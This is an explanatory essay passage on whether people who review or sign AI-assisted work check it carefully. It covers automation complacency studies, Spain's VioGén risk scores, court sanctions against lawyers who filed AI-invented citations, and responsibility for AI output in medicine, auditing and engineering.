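People can also become less careful when checking after a reliable human colleague. Cymek and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second checked less often over time and missed more than people working alone. Because that experiment involved no machine to trust, it makes loafing a more plausible explanation for the results of the robot experiment.

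Other experiments found no loafing, or found that people worked harder. In a 2020 study by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people filled gift bags with cotton balls alone, with a human partner or with a robot partner, and their speed and error rate did not differ. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites earlier research in which people did not loaf when they followed a moderately reliable partner and worked harder when they followed a poor one. *Idle Minds*, a series of experiments on teams of people and AI, found that AI's effect on loafing varied.

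There is less evidence about people who review the work of language models. The students in Bergh and colleagues' study wrote code with ChatGPT rather than checking code that an agent had finished. A closer test would give reviewers an agent's completed work with known errors and compare those reviewers with people who had no agent.

### When the machine gets better

The research on complacency that the NTSB cited after the Uber crash suggests that people may check a better machine less carefully. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* explains this with a simple model in which a reviewer can either accept the machine's answer or make the effort to find the right one. Suppose that a correct decision is worth 1 and the effort of checking subtracts 0.1. If the machine's answer is 88 per cent likely to be right, checking is worthwhile because it yields 0.9 instead of 0.88, and the final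 decision is always correct. If a better machine raises the probability to 92 per cent, accepting its answer yields 0.92, so the reviewer stops checking and accuracy falls from 100 to 92 per cent.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, mostly with the help of an AI tool. He built the applications from survey data that included people's scores on a maths test, so he knew which candidates were good enough at maths to interview. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their tool was and could earn a bonus of up to 20 dollars for accuracy. The table shows approximate results for the last 32 applications, after a practice phase. The figures for correct decisions use the method from *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), a critique of the experiment.

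| Accuracy of the AI tool | Time per application | How often recruiters followed the tool | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 20 seconds | – | 72% |
| 75% | 30 seconds | 53% | 75% |
| 85% | 19 seconds | 74% | 74% |
| 100% | 19 seconds | 85% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85 per cent tool spent less time than those with the 75 per cent tool, but about as much as those with no tool. The weaker tool therefore seems to have made people more careful, rather than the better one making them less so. The number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, another measure of effort, did not differ significantly between the two tools.

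The evidence that the better tool led to worse decisions is weak. The one-point difference in correct decisions was not significant. Recruiters with the weaker tool did better on a ten-point scale that also took their confidence into account, but only by about 0.2 points, and the difference was of borderline significance. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would reappear if the experiment were repeated, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time.

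His more serious objection is that recruiters with the 85 per cent tool would have done better to accept all its recommendations. Overruling it lowered accuracy by about 11 points. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that reviewers who try will find the right answer, but his recruiters were right only 72 per cent of the time without help. More effort improves the outcome only if reviewers can recognise the machine's mistakes. The students in Berlin could, since those working alone found most of the defects the robot missed, even though the robot was better overall.

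### What a second reviewer adds

Small changes in attention matter when a reviewer handles many items. Suppose that an agent gets 50 of 1,000 items wrong, and that a reviewer catches 40 of those mistakes when alert but 20 when relying on the machine.

| Who reviews the items | Mistakes left |
|---|---|
| One alert reviewer | 10 |
| One reviewer relying on the machine | 30 |
| Two alert reviewers whose lapses are independent | 2 |
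| Two reviewers relying on the machine whose lapses are independent | 18 |
| Two reviewers relying on the machine who overlook the same mistakes | 30 |

If two reviewers rely on the machine and their lapses are independent, the second catches 40 per cent of the 30 mistakes the first missed, leaving 18. If both overlook the same mistakes, perhaps because they look only where the machine has marked something, the second catches none of the 30. Most real pairs probably fall somewhere in between. Even three such reviewers with independent lapses would leave about 11 mistakes, slightly more than one alert reviewer working alone would leave.

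The real difference may be smaller than in this example. At the rates in the circuit-board experiment, a reviewer would miss about 8 of the 50 mistakes if they performed like the students working alone, and about 17 if they performed like the students checking after the robot.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says a second reviewer can either check the first reviewer's decision, or the two can judge the case without seeing each other's decisions. Separate judgments should make their lapses more independent, but they may still make the same mistake if both see the same misleading output from the machine. The EU's AI Act requires separate checks for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance. According to a Council of Europe document, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows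 exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

### Holding the reviewer accountable

The students in Berlin received course credit and no feedback on their performance, so missing a scratch had little consequence for them. The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers look harder when they must answer for mistakes. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability can improve performance. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation could mislead them. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

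*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a test in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an automated aid. Students whose aid was 60 per cent reliable made more mistakes than those whose aid was 80 per cent reliable. That difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance. Accountability may therefore help most when the machine is often wrong, and may help less when people supervise an agent that errs in only one item in twenty.

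What reviewers are accountable for also matters. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used automated comparisons of income data to demand repayments from people on welfare. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but EDPS says management's targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Checking too slowly threatened the employees' positions. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, similarly point to research in which accountability often made people try harder but sometimes worsened their decisions, because they anticipated what someone else wanted.

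Reviewers also need to know in advance what they are answerable for. A manager who learns only after a loss that she was answerable for account numbers can't go back and check the batch more carefully. Even if she knows beforehand, she may believe for months that her checking is good enough if she hears about her mistakes only when a supplier complains.

Firms could give reviewers feedback sooner by planting errors in an agent's work, as airport security does with X-ray images. Airport software inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A firm would have to remove its planted errors before they caused harm. With 20 planted errors, an alert reviewer from the example above would catch about 16 and one relying on the machine about 8. The results would also show whether a reviewer is able to spot the errors at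 all, which a threat of punishment cannot do.

### The Spanish police and the 95 per cent

In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again. An officer records details such as previous assaults and the victim's circumstances, and a formula turns these into a risk score that guides how much protection the victim receives. Officers can raise the score if they think the danger is greater. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases, and concludes that the decision is in effect left to an algorithm.

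EDPS cites this figure more cautiously, saying that such high agreement may reflect trust in the tool, while also raising doubts about whether officers exercise their own judgment. The figure may also be old, since AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes an identical 95 per cent to a 2014 study. Eticas audited the system from outside, by reverse engineering, after the Spanish ministry did not take up its offer of an internal audit.

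A high rate of agreement alone does not prove that officers accept the scores without checking them. Imagine two police stations that each handle 1,000 cases, 50 of them with a wrong score. At the first, officers correct 40 of the wrong scores and mistakenly change 10 that were right. At the second, they change 50 scores at random, which corrects only two or three of the wrong ones. Both stations agree with the software 95 per cent of the time. Similarly, a doctor who sends an AI-drafted message unedited may or may not have checked it. VioGén's score also depends on the officer's own answers, so it includes some human judgment before anyone decides whether to change it.

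Accepting a wrong score can still have terrible consequences. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes how VioGén rated Lobna Hemid as low risk in Madrid in 2022. Police accepted the score and sent her home without further protection. Seven weeks later, her husband stabbed her to death. The article also says that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall, so a rule that made officers depart from its scores more often could lead to some deaths as well as prevent others.

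An auditor checking whether officers judge the risk themselves would need to know how often they change the scores that are wrong. Later attacks give some indication of which scores were wrong, though protection may prevent an attack that the score correctly predicted. Officers could also record their own estimate before they see the software's, as some radiologists do with AI. If an officer writes "high risk" and then accepts a score of "low", the record shows that the software changed the decision.

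## Lawyers who signed filings with invented citations

A lawyer who overlooks an invented case in a court filing can lose money, clients and the right to practise, whereas the students who missed defects on circuit boards lost nothing. Lawyers face these penalties because signing a filing certifies that they have looked into what it claims.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, an air-travel treaty with a two-year limit. On 1 March 2023 Mata's lawyers filed a response citing court decisions that supported his position, at least six of which did not exist. The sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, from the Southern District of New York, describes how the invented decisions ended up in the filing.

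Steven Schwartz, who wrote the response, had about 30 years' experience in litigation but said he had only practised in state courts. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, then asked for cases that supported the argument, and then for more. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the response. LoDuca, who had worked with Schwartz for over 25 years, read it for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases.

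Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. In April Judge Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca got more time by claiming to be on holiday, but it was Schwartz who was away. LoDuca then swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with excerpts of the supposed decisions attached. One decision began as a claim over a man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Schwartz had searched for its full text without success, but did not tell the court. Neither lawyer admitted that the cases were bogus until 25 May.

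Judge Castel imposed a joint penalty of 5,000 dollars on the two lawyers and their firm. He also required them to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the fake decisions. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done in March or April.

Because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, he had to find bad faith, not just carelessness. He found it partly in LoDuca's decision to sign without making any inquiry. He also applied the doctrine of "conscious avoidance", which treats a person who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as knowing it. This is narrower than a benighting act because it requires a particular suspicion. Schwartz had several by April, while the manager who scrolled through 200 supplier payments had none, though she may have caused her own ignorance.

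### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs, submits or later relies on a written filing in a federal civil case certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, to the best of their knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". They are therefore certifying that they made such an inquiry, as well as that their belief is honest.

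Castel discussed an earlier case in which a judge declined to sanction a junior lawyer who had signed a complaint containing a false statement about the client. The lawyer had relied on the client's sworn confirmation and the firm's files, and had no reason to suspect either. Under the rule, then, signers may use other people's work, but they must answer for whether relying on it was reasonable. Lawyers call this kind of duty non-delegable.

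In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the same reasoning to AI under its own rules. It disciplined two immigration lawyers over briefs with invented cases, but stressed that it was not punishing them for using AI. Its rules do not regulate whether a lawyer writes a brief alone, gives part of it to a subordinate or uses software. The lawyers broke the rules by what they filed and what they then told the court about it.

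It makes sense to place the duty on whoever signs, because the signature identifies someone who answers for the filing however it was produced. If the duty could be passed on, a lead lawyer could say that he had relied on his co-counsel, who could say that he had relied on the software, which nobody can fine or suspend. The court and the opposing side would then have to investigate how the office worked before they could hold anyone to account.

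### How courts divide fault within a team

A court can hold every signer responsible and still punish them differently. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in the District of Kansas, five lawyers signed filings that contained invented quotations and a non-existent case. Judge Julie Robinson found that all five had violated Rule 11, then set the sanctions according to their roles. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* gives the smaller fines. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026) puts the highest at 5,000 dollars, which must be Sandeep Seth's.

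| Lawyer | Part in the filings | Fine in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Drafted them with AI and did not verify the citations | 5,000 |
| Christopher Joe | Led the case but never looked at the documents | 3,000 |
| Kenneth Kula | Worked on a separate response due at the same time | 3,000 |
| David Cooper | As local counsel, read the drafts on the day they were due but did not check citations | 1,000 |
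| Michael Doell | Drafted some early sections of one filing | None |

Seth said his mother and aunt were both in hospital at the time and died soon afterwards. None of the lawyers had asked the court for an extension. Cooper said no quotation or citation had caught his attention and he had relied on the two colleagues he understood to be the drafters. His fine was a third of Joe's, which seems right if a lawyer who leads a case and reads nothing is more at fault than one who reads everything but checks too little. The court's docket still listed the previous lead lawyer as active more than a year after his death.

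In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the Northern District of Alabama sanctioned the lawyers much more severely but spared their firm, Butler Snow. They were defending a former head of Alabama's prison system and had filed two motions with invented citations. Legal AI Governance, an unofficial case tracker, reports that a partner, Matthew Reeves, had used ChatGPT and not verified the results. Judge Anna Manasco held three of the five signing lawyers responsible, according to the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. One was William Lunsford, the head of his division at the firm, according to the Associated Press' *Lawyers reprimanded over AI-written court filings* (2025).

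Manasco removed all three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. They also had to send her order to all their clients and to the opposing lawyers and judges in their pending cases. EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* says that she considered the fines and embarrassment of earlier cases too weak a deterrent. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court rules on AI, notes that she held that Rule 11 does not apply to motions of this type, so lawyers can be sanctioned even where that rule does not apply.

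She found that Butler Snow had "acted reasonably" to prevent the misconduct. According to the tracker, the firm's June 2023 policy required written approval for AI use and independent verification of the output. Rule 11, by contrast, makes a firm jointly responsible except in exceptional circumstances, and Schwartz and LoDuca's firm had none. It is fair to spare a careful firm, but a written policy alone should not be enough to show care. The firm in *LNU v. Blanche* had banned AI and told its brief writers to check all their citations. Those writers were law graduates without licences, and their supervising lawyers admitted that they did not normally vet the citations. Mike Sethi signed the briefs even though no licensed lawyer had read the cases cited in them.

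### A paralegal, a trainee and a client

In England, the High Court dealt with two cases together in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In one, Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, had cited five non-existent decisions on behalf of a homeless man. When the council's solicitor asked about them, a paralegal at the law centre that had hired Forey repeatedly asked her for copies. Forey instead drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". The paralegal's supervisor, the solicitor Victor Amadigwe, told her to change "I" to "we" and send it.

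The High Court found the paralegal "not at fault in any way". An earlier judge could not have known this, because the reply came from her email account and the centre's internal notes were still confidential. The court referred Amadigwe to his regulator because he responded inadequately after the council's letters had put him on notice. Forey denied using AI to prepare the case. The court concluded that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully, and that either would be contempt of court. It did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because of open questions about who had trained and supervised her. Forey said nobody had checked her written work, but her chambers disputed this.

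The other case was a claim for £89.4 million. The client had used AI and other online tools for the legal research, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, repeated it in a witness statement without checking it. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one was to an invented decision attributed to the judge hearing the case. The client accepted the blame and tried to clear his solicitor. The High Court said the client's errors did not absolve Hussain and referred him to his regulator.

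These decisions mostly shift blame in the opposite direction from Elish's moral crumple zone. The person nearest the error was often a paralegal, an unlicensed graduate or a client, but the courts blamed whoever had the authority to stop the filing. Lawyers do sometimes try to blame their subordinates. Vaquill, a company that sells access to American legal data, describes a Colorado lawyer who found his fake citations before a hearing, kept quiet and then falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.

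### Old duties to supervise

Lawyers had a duty to supervise work done for them before chatbots existed. Under their professional rules, solicitors in England and Wales remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf. The High Court held that relying on AI research is no different from relying on a trainee. California's Rule 5.1 of professional conduct covers managers and supervisors in law firms. The court in *Hill v. Workday* (2026) took it to mean that a supervising lawyer should, at minimum, read and understand every pleading and check its citations.

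In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association, the main national body for lawyers, told managing lawyers to set clear policies on generative AI, according to Vaquill. The association added that how much verification a lawyer needs to do "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". That flexibility makes sense for summarising a client's emails, but judges have allowed less of it for court filings. The Ninth Circuit told lawyers to read everything they cite, whether or not AI drafted the filing.

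Using a tool made for lawyers does not reduce the duty either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research systems that look up real documents before answering. Newer versions may do better, but in April 2026 another federal appeals court removed a lawyer from a criminal case over errors in briefs he had prepared with CoCounsel, a tool from the legal publisher Westlaw.

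### What the count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. It contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

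Not every entry records a punishment. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 marked as leading to a professional sanction and 158 with a payment of more than $1 (median $3,000). Many of the others record a warning or an order to explain. Most entries do not identify the AI tool.

Charlotin's database cannot show how often lawyers file invented citations, because nobody knows how many filings they prepare with AI. The 587 entries would be about 6 per cent of 10,000 such filings but only 0.06 per cent of a million. Charlotin points out that he does not track all fake citations, and many probably go unnoticed. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the government's lawyers answered a brief without flagging the invented cases in it.

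The growth is also hard to interpret, because judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for fakes. Ochsner reported in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that new cases had reached five or six a day by December 2025. The database listed 1,522 cases around 8 April 2026 and has since grown by between three and four a day. Either courts are finding fewer invented citations or Charlotin is recording them more slowly.

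### Does signing make lawyers check?

One argument for holding the lawyer who signed the filing responsible is that judges have been able to fine, suspend and remove lawyers without having to prove who typed the prompt. The penalties have also grown. Toohey reports in *Orange County immigration attorneys suspended for filing briefs filled with AI-hallucinated errors* that Sethi and his colleague William Rounds each received a $2,500 fine and a six-month suspension from the Ninth Circuit. In April 2026, two California lawyers faced disciplinary charges and a third accepted a short suspension, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *AI Hallucinations Put Three California Lawyers In State Bar Crosshairs* (2026).

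Others can point out that such cases keep occurring. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls hoping in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate" other lawyers, and calls that hope naive. The law firm Steptoe describes a Mississippi dispute in which both sides cited cases that AI had invented, and the judge removed all four lawyers in June 2026.

The sanctions show that courts can hold a signer to account afterwards. The database can't show how many lawyers check beforehand because they fear a sanction, since a lawyer who finds and deletes a fake never appears in it. For the same reason, it can't prove that signing fails to deter. The growth in cases does show that signing doesn't reliably make lawyers check. A better test would take a random sample of filings each year and look up every citation, which would give the rate of invented citations rather than only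 a count. Software could do much of this cheaply. Charlotin has built a citation checker, and *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, considers the use of such software by courts.

Fines alone give lawyers a weak incentive to check citations. Suppose checking a brief takes 40 minutes of a lawyer's time, worth 200 dollars, and the fine for an invented case is the median 3,000 dollars. A lawyer who cared only about money would check only if the chance of filing a fake and getting caught exceeded one in fifteen. The risk of losing a case, or of having to send a judge's reprimand to every client, strengthens the incentive. But no penalty deters a lawyer who does not see the risk. Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up", which was more believable in March 2023 than it would be from any lawyer now.

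Courts have also given considerable weight to whether lawyers are honest afterwards. Sethi first told the Ninth Circuit that the fakes were typographical errors and replaced them with real cases that had similar names. At the hearing, Rounds denied several times that anyone had used AI before conceding it was possible. The court said that lesser sanctions might have been enough if they had admitted the AI use and apologised when they first tried to correct the brief. The Fifth Circuit (2026) took a similar view in *Fletcher v. Experian*, where it fined a lawyer 2,500 dollars, according to Vaquill. This approach encourages lawyers to own up, which limits the damage. But the heaviest penalties are partly for dishonesty, so they overstate what a lawyer risks merely by failing to check.

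Some courts want a more specific promise. UNC Law Library describes a new state rule that requires filings to include a verification that the authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI across its whole region but decided against it. A certificate adds little to the legal duty, although it might stop a signer from assuming that a colleague has checked the citations. The High Court put more weight on managers, saying that guidance alone was "insufficient" and that in future it would ask whether the heads of firms and chambers had taken practical steps. The law centre now requires staff to check every citation from a barrister, and Sethi's firm has hired a licensed lawyer to read its briefs.

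### Minutes for a fake, hours for a misreading

By the standard for reviewers, LoDuca's accountability was real. He filed the response two days before the deadline, and looking up the nine decisions the judge later asked for would have taken 18 minutes at two minutes each. Schwartz knew of free websites that would have been enough for this check. LoDuca could have refused to sign, and his reputation and licence were at stake. He did not need to understand ChatGPT, because a lawyer ought to read a case before citing it, whatever its source. Forey had less experience and perhaps little support, but she could have searched the National Archives' free collection of judgments. Blaming signers for citing nonexistent cases is fairer than almost any other blame in this field, and certainly fairer than blaming a safety driver for failing to stay alert through 39 uneventful minutes. The paralegal's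 case is different because she had no authority over the argument and did what her supervisor told her.

Real cases that a brief misdescribes are harder to catch than invented ones. The Ninth Circuit warned that they may prove more dangerous in the long run, because a quick lookup will not always expose them. The Kansas filing cited a real patent decision, *Liquid Dynamics*, as support for admitting an expert who had misread a patent's terms. But in a footnote to that decision, the appeals court had approved excluding an expert's opinion because it relied on a wrong reading. Cooper would have had to study the decision, not just confirm that it existed, to see that it undermined his side's argument.

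If a brief cites 30 cases, looking them all up at two minutes each takes an hour, and reading them at 20 minutes each takes ten hours. A local lawyer who receives the draft on the day it is due may not have time to read them all. But unlike the manager with thirty batches of payments a day, lawyers can ask for an extension, as Mata's lawyers did successfully, or cite fewer cases.

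## Signatures on clinical notes, audit reports and engineering drawings

Doctors, auditors and engineers, like lawyers, sign work that AI has helped to produce. They often can't check it as easily as a lawyer can check a citation by looking up the case, and their professions expect different things of them before they sign.

### Notes and messages from the clinic

An AI scribe records a patient's visit, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. The doctor can correct the draft before signing it, and signing makes it the doctor's own account of the visit. Doctors have an advantage over most reviewers of AI work because they were in the room. But a doctor who sees 20 patients and signs all the notes in the evening may no longer remember whether the ninth patient's chest pain began on Tuesday or Thursday.

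Omissions are also harder to spot than invented information. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), lists five faults that language models can introduce: invented information, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. The FRC wrote the list for auditors, but the same faults can occur in a clinical note. A doctor may notice an invented allergy because it is on the page, but can catch an omitted one only by remembering the conversation or going back to the recording, if the clinic has kept one.

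Doctors also put their names to AI-drafted replies to patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a simulation in which GPT-4, now an old model, answered messages from patients aged 12 to 17 and from people writing on their behalf. The model recognised 76 per cent of the messages written by someone other than the patient. For the rest, a doctor would have to notice who had written the message to avoid sending a teenager's medical details to a parent. Fewer than 1 per cent of the drafts revealed confidential information that nobody had asked for.

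In another simulation in the same review, health professionals evaluated 20 replies, half by doctors and half by the even older GPT-3.5. They recognised 73 per cent of the AI's replies but mistook the doctors' replies for AI half the time. Patients are unlikely to do better, so they cannot tell from the wording whether the doctor named at the bottom wrote the message or even read it.

### The risk of overruling a correct AI

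A radiologist who signs a report on a scan may have to decide whether to overrule an AI system. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI* led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, 1,334 American adults acted as mock jurors and read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Versions of the story differed in whether an AI system had also examined the scan and, if so, whether it had agreed with the radiologist.

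AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that study participants were more likely to consider the radiologist at fault for missing an abnormality if the AI had detected it. AZmed, which sells radiology AI, reports that 72.9 per cent of them judged against the radiologist in that situation. They were more lenient when the radiologist had agreed with the AI. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that missing what an AI correctly finds "could be worse" for radiologists than missing something when no AI was involved.

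This fits the earlier evidence that people assign blame by imagining what someone could have done differently. When an AI has flagged a scan, jurors can easily picture the radiologist heeding the warning, even though the scan is no easier to read.

Harsher judgment of radiologists who overrule an AI can also push them to defer to it when they think it is wrong. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers healthy, and she is right about 95 of them. If she overrules the AI every time, she misses five abnormalities and risks being judged more harshly for each than if she had worked alone. If she always defers to it, 95 healthy people undergo needless follow-up. A radiologist who worried only about lawsuits might well defer, even though the hospital wants her signature for her independent judgment. The study cannot show how strong this pressure is, because its cases all concerned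 missed abnormalities. It did not test how jurors would treat a radiologist who accepted a false alarm that led to unnecessary surgery.

Telling participants how often the AI was wrong reduced the effect. That seems fair, since ignoring a warning is less careless if most such warnings are false. Reviewing a scan twice may also help. In a 2026 follow-up, which Penn State says used the same hypothetical case, nearly 75 per cent of mock jurors found that a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once had failed in their duty of care. The figure fell to 53 per cent when the radiologist had reviewed it twice but reached the same wrong conclusion.

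The second review in the story did not help the patient. In practice, a second look might catch more abnormalities, but a hospital could also require one mainly for legal protection, and a hurried radiologist could meet the requirement with another click. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, adds that the study cannot predict real verdicts and that nobody knows whether a second review would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality too.

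### What an audit partner answers for

An audit report gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly. The engagement partner, who leads the audit, is responsible for that opinion but does not check every transaction behind it. Audits provide reasonable assurance, not certainty, so the partner has to judge whether the team has gathered enough reliable evidence.

Using AI does not change who answers for the audit. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* says the firm and the engagement partner "retain full responsibility for audit quality". In the United States, according to the Federal Register (2024), the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, clarified the partner's duty of due professional care in a new standard. American firms also name the partner on a filing called Form AP. Peirce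 (2024), then a commissioner at the US securities regulator, quotes the PCAOB's view that the market consequences of being named fall "primarily (if not exclusively)" on the partner.

In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on AI that it calls the first from any audit regulator (FRC, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). The guidance includes two invented examples in which auditors check an AI tool's work in very different ways.

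In one example, an audit firm uses a language model to summarise a company's board minutes and flag what may matter to the audit. The auditor must still read the minutes. The firm considered a more complex system that might have made that reading unnecessary, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough.

In the other, a model examines the company's contracts for signs of misstated revenue, such as refund terms or bonuses. The tool gives each contract a risk score, and auditors test those above a threshold. An auditor considers whether the results fit their understanding of the company, but nobody reviews each contract's score. The firm otherwise relies on having tested the tool, trained its staff and instructed the model to request help with uncertain cases.

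The FRC's argument for allowing this is that an imperfect tool can still make auditors less likely to miss a serious error across the whole audit. Suppose that 100 of a company's 2,000 contracts are risky. A random sample of 120 would include about six of them. If the tool instead selects 120 contracts, including 85 risky ones, the auditors test far more of the risky contracts, although they never look at the other 15. The real gain would be smaller because auditors often already choose their samples by risk.

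The weakest of these safeguards is the tool asking for help when it is unsure. The FRC warns that a tool can sound "fluent and confident even when it is wrong", so a contract that it confidently misreads may never reach a human. The partner also depends on tests run by a central technical team, which keeps most of the records. The partner can order more work or refuse to sign, and has a reputation to lose, but may not know enough to tell when the tool is failing.

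It matters whether the partner's reliance on the tool is reasonable, as it does when lawyers rely on a colleague's work. A partner who knows how often the tool missed risky contracts in testing, and whether those contracts resembled the client's, can judge how much other evidence the audit needs. If the partner knows only that the tool is on the firm's approved list, their accountability for what it missed is little more than a formality.

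American regulators have been less specific about AI. In November 2025, PCAOB board member Christina Ho said the regulator had fallen behind on technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). CalCPA, a professional body for accountants in California, says that amendments in force for 2026 audits require auditors to evaluate the reliability of information they process with technology-based tools. The amendments do not cover AI specifically, so firms assume that existing standards permit its use, but the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this. The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, believes AI will strengthen accounting but can do only part of an auditor's job, as Hood (2026) reports in *PCAOB's Logothetis*.

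CalCPA also reports that PCAOB inspectors have faulted firms that used AI to find unusual accounting entries without recording how they had calibrated it or assessed its false alarms. The missing records are a deficiency even if the AI's output was correct. Having to keep these records gives partners a reason to ask how a tool works before anything goes wrong. However, one PCAOB board member warned that excessive demands for documentation could make AI harder to defend than manual sampling.

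The international standard-setter for auditing published the first part of a non-binding guide to AI tools in November 2026, according to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026). The part on using and overseeing these tools in individual audits should follow in 2027.

### Deloitte's refund

Deloitte, one of the largest audit firms, made its best-known AI mistake in a consulting report. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned it to review part of a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The department paid A$440,000 (about US$290,000) and published the report in July 2025. According to Newsday (2025), the report contained references to nonexistent academic papers and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher, drew attention to the errors.

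Deloitte admitted using generative AI to help produce the report and agreed to refund part of the fee. It also supplied a corrected version dated 26 September (Willison, 2025, *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI*). In October, Deloitte apologised to the head of the department (Deloitte, 2025).

City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* says the work was called an "independent assurance review", but it was not an audit of a company's accounts, so it did not require an engagement partner's audit opinion. The refund held the firm to account, but it did not identify who should have looked up the references or put that person's licence at risk. A required signature would have made it easier to find someone to question, but as the court cases show, it would not have guaranteed that anyone checked the references.

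The consequences are more personal for American tax advisers. In June 2026, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) office that regulates their conduct cited an Australian report with the same faults as Deloitte's. Mondaq's *IRS Office Of Professional Responsibility Issues Introductory Guidelines On Artificial Intelligence Use* says advisers must thoroughly review AI-generated content before giving it to clients or the IRS. Firm leaders can face discipline if they wilfully, recklessly or grossly fail to set up adequate procedures.

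The IRS guidance also warns that "if the system's logic is opaque, reliance may be unreasonable". Taken literally, that would discourage reliance on almost any language model. The FRC is more permissive: it accepts that audit firms usually cannot obtain a model's training data, and it allows them to use components whose internal logic they cannot evaluate, though they may need to test the results more extensively. This approach is more practical for a tool that firms use thousands of times and can test against known answers. A single piece of tax advice has no such track record, so the adviser has to check the answer itself.

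### Responsible charge

Engineers in the United States sign plans and mark them with a professional seal. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion by the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers, cites the society's code, which forbids engineers to sign any plan "not prepared under their direction and control". The engineer must be in "responsible charge", which means taking part from conception to completion and either making the engineering decisions or supervising the people who make them. Reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them does not meet this requirement.

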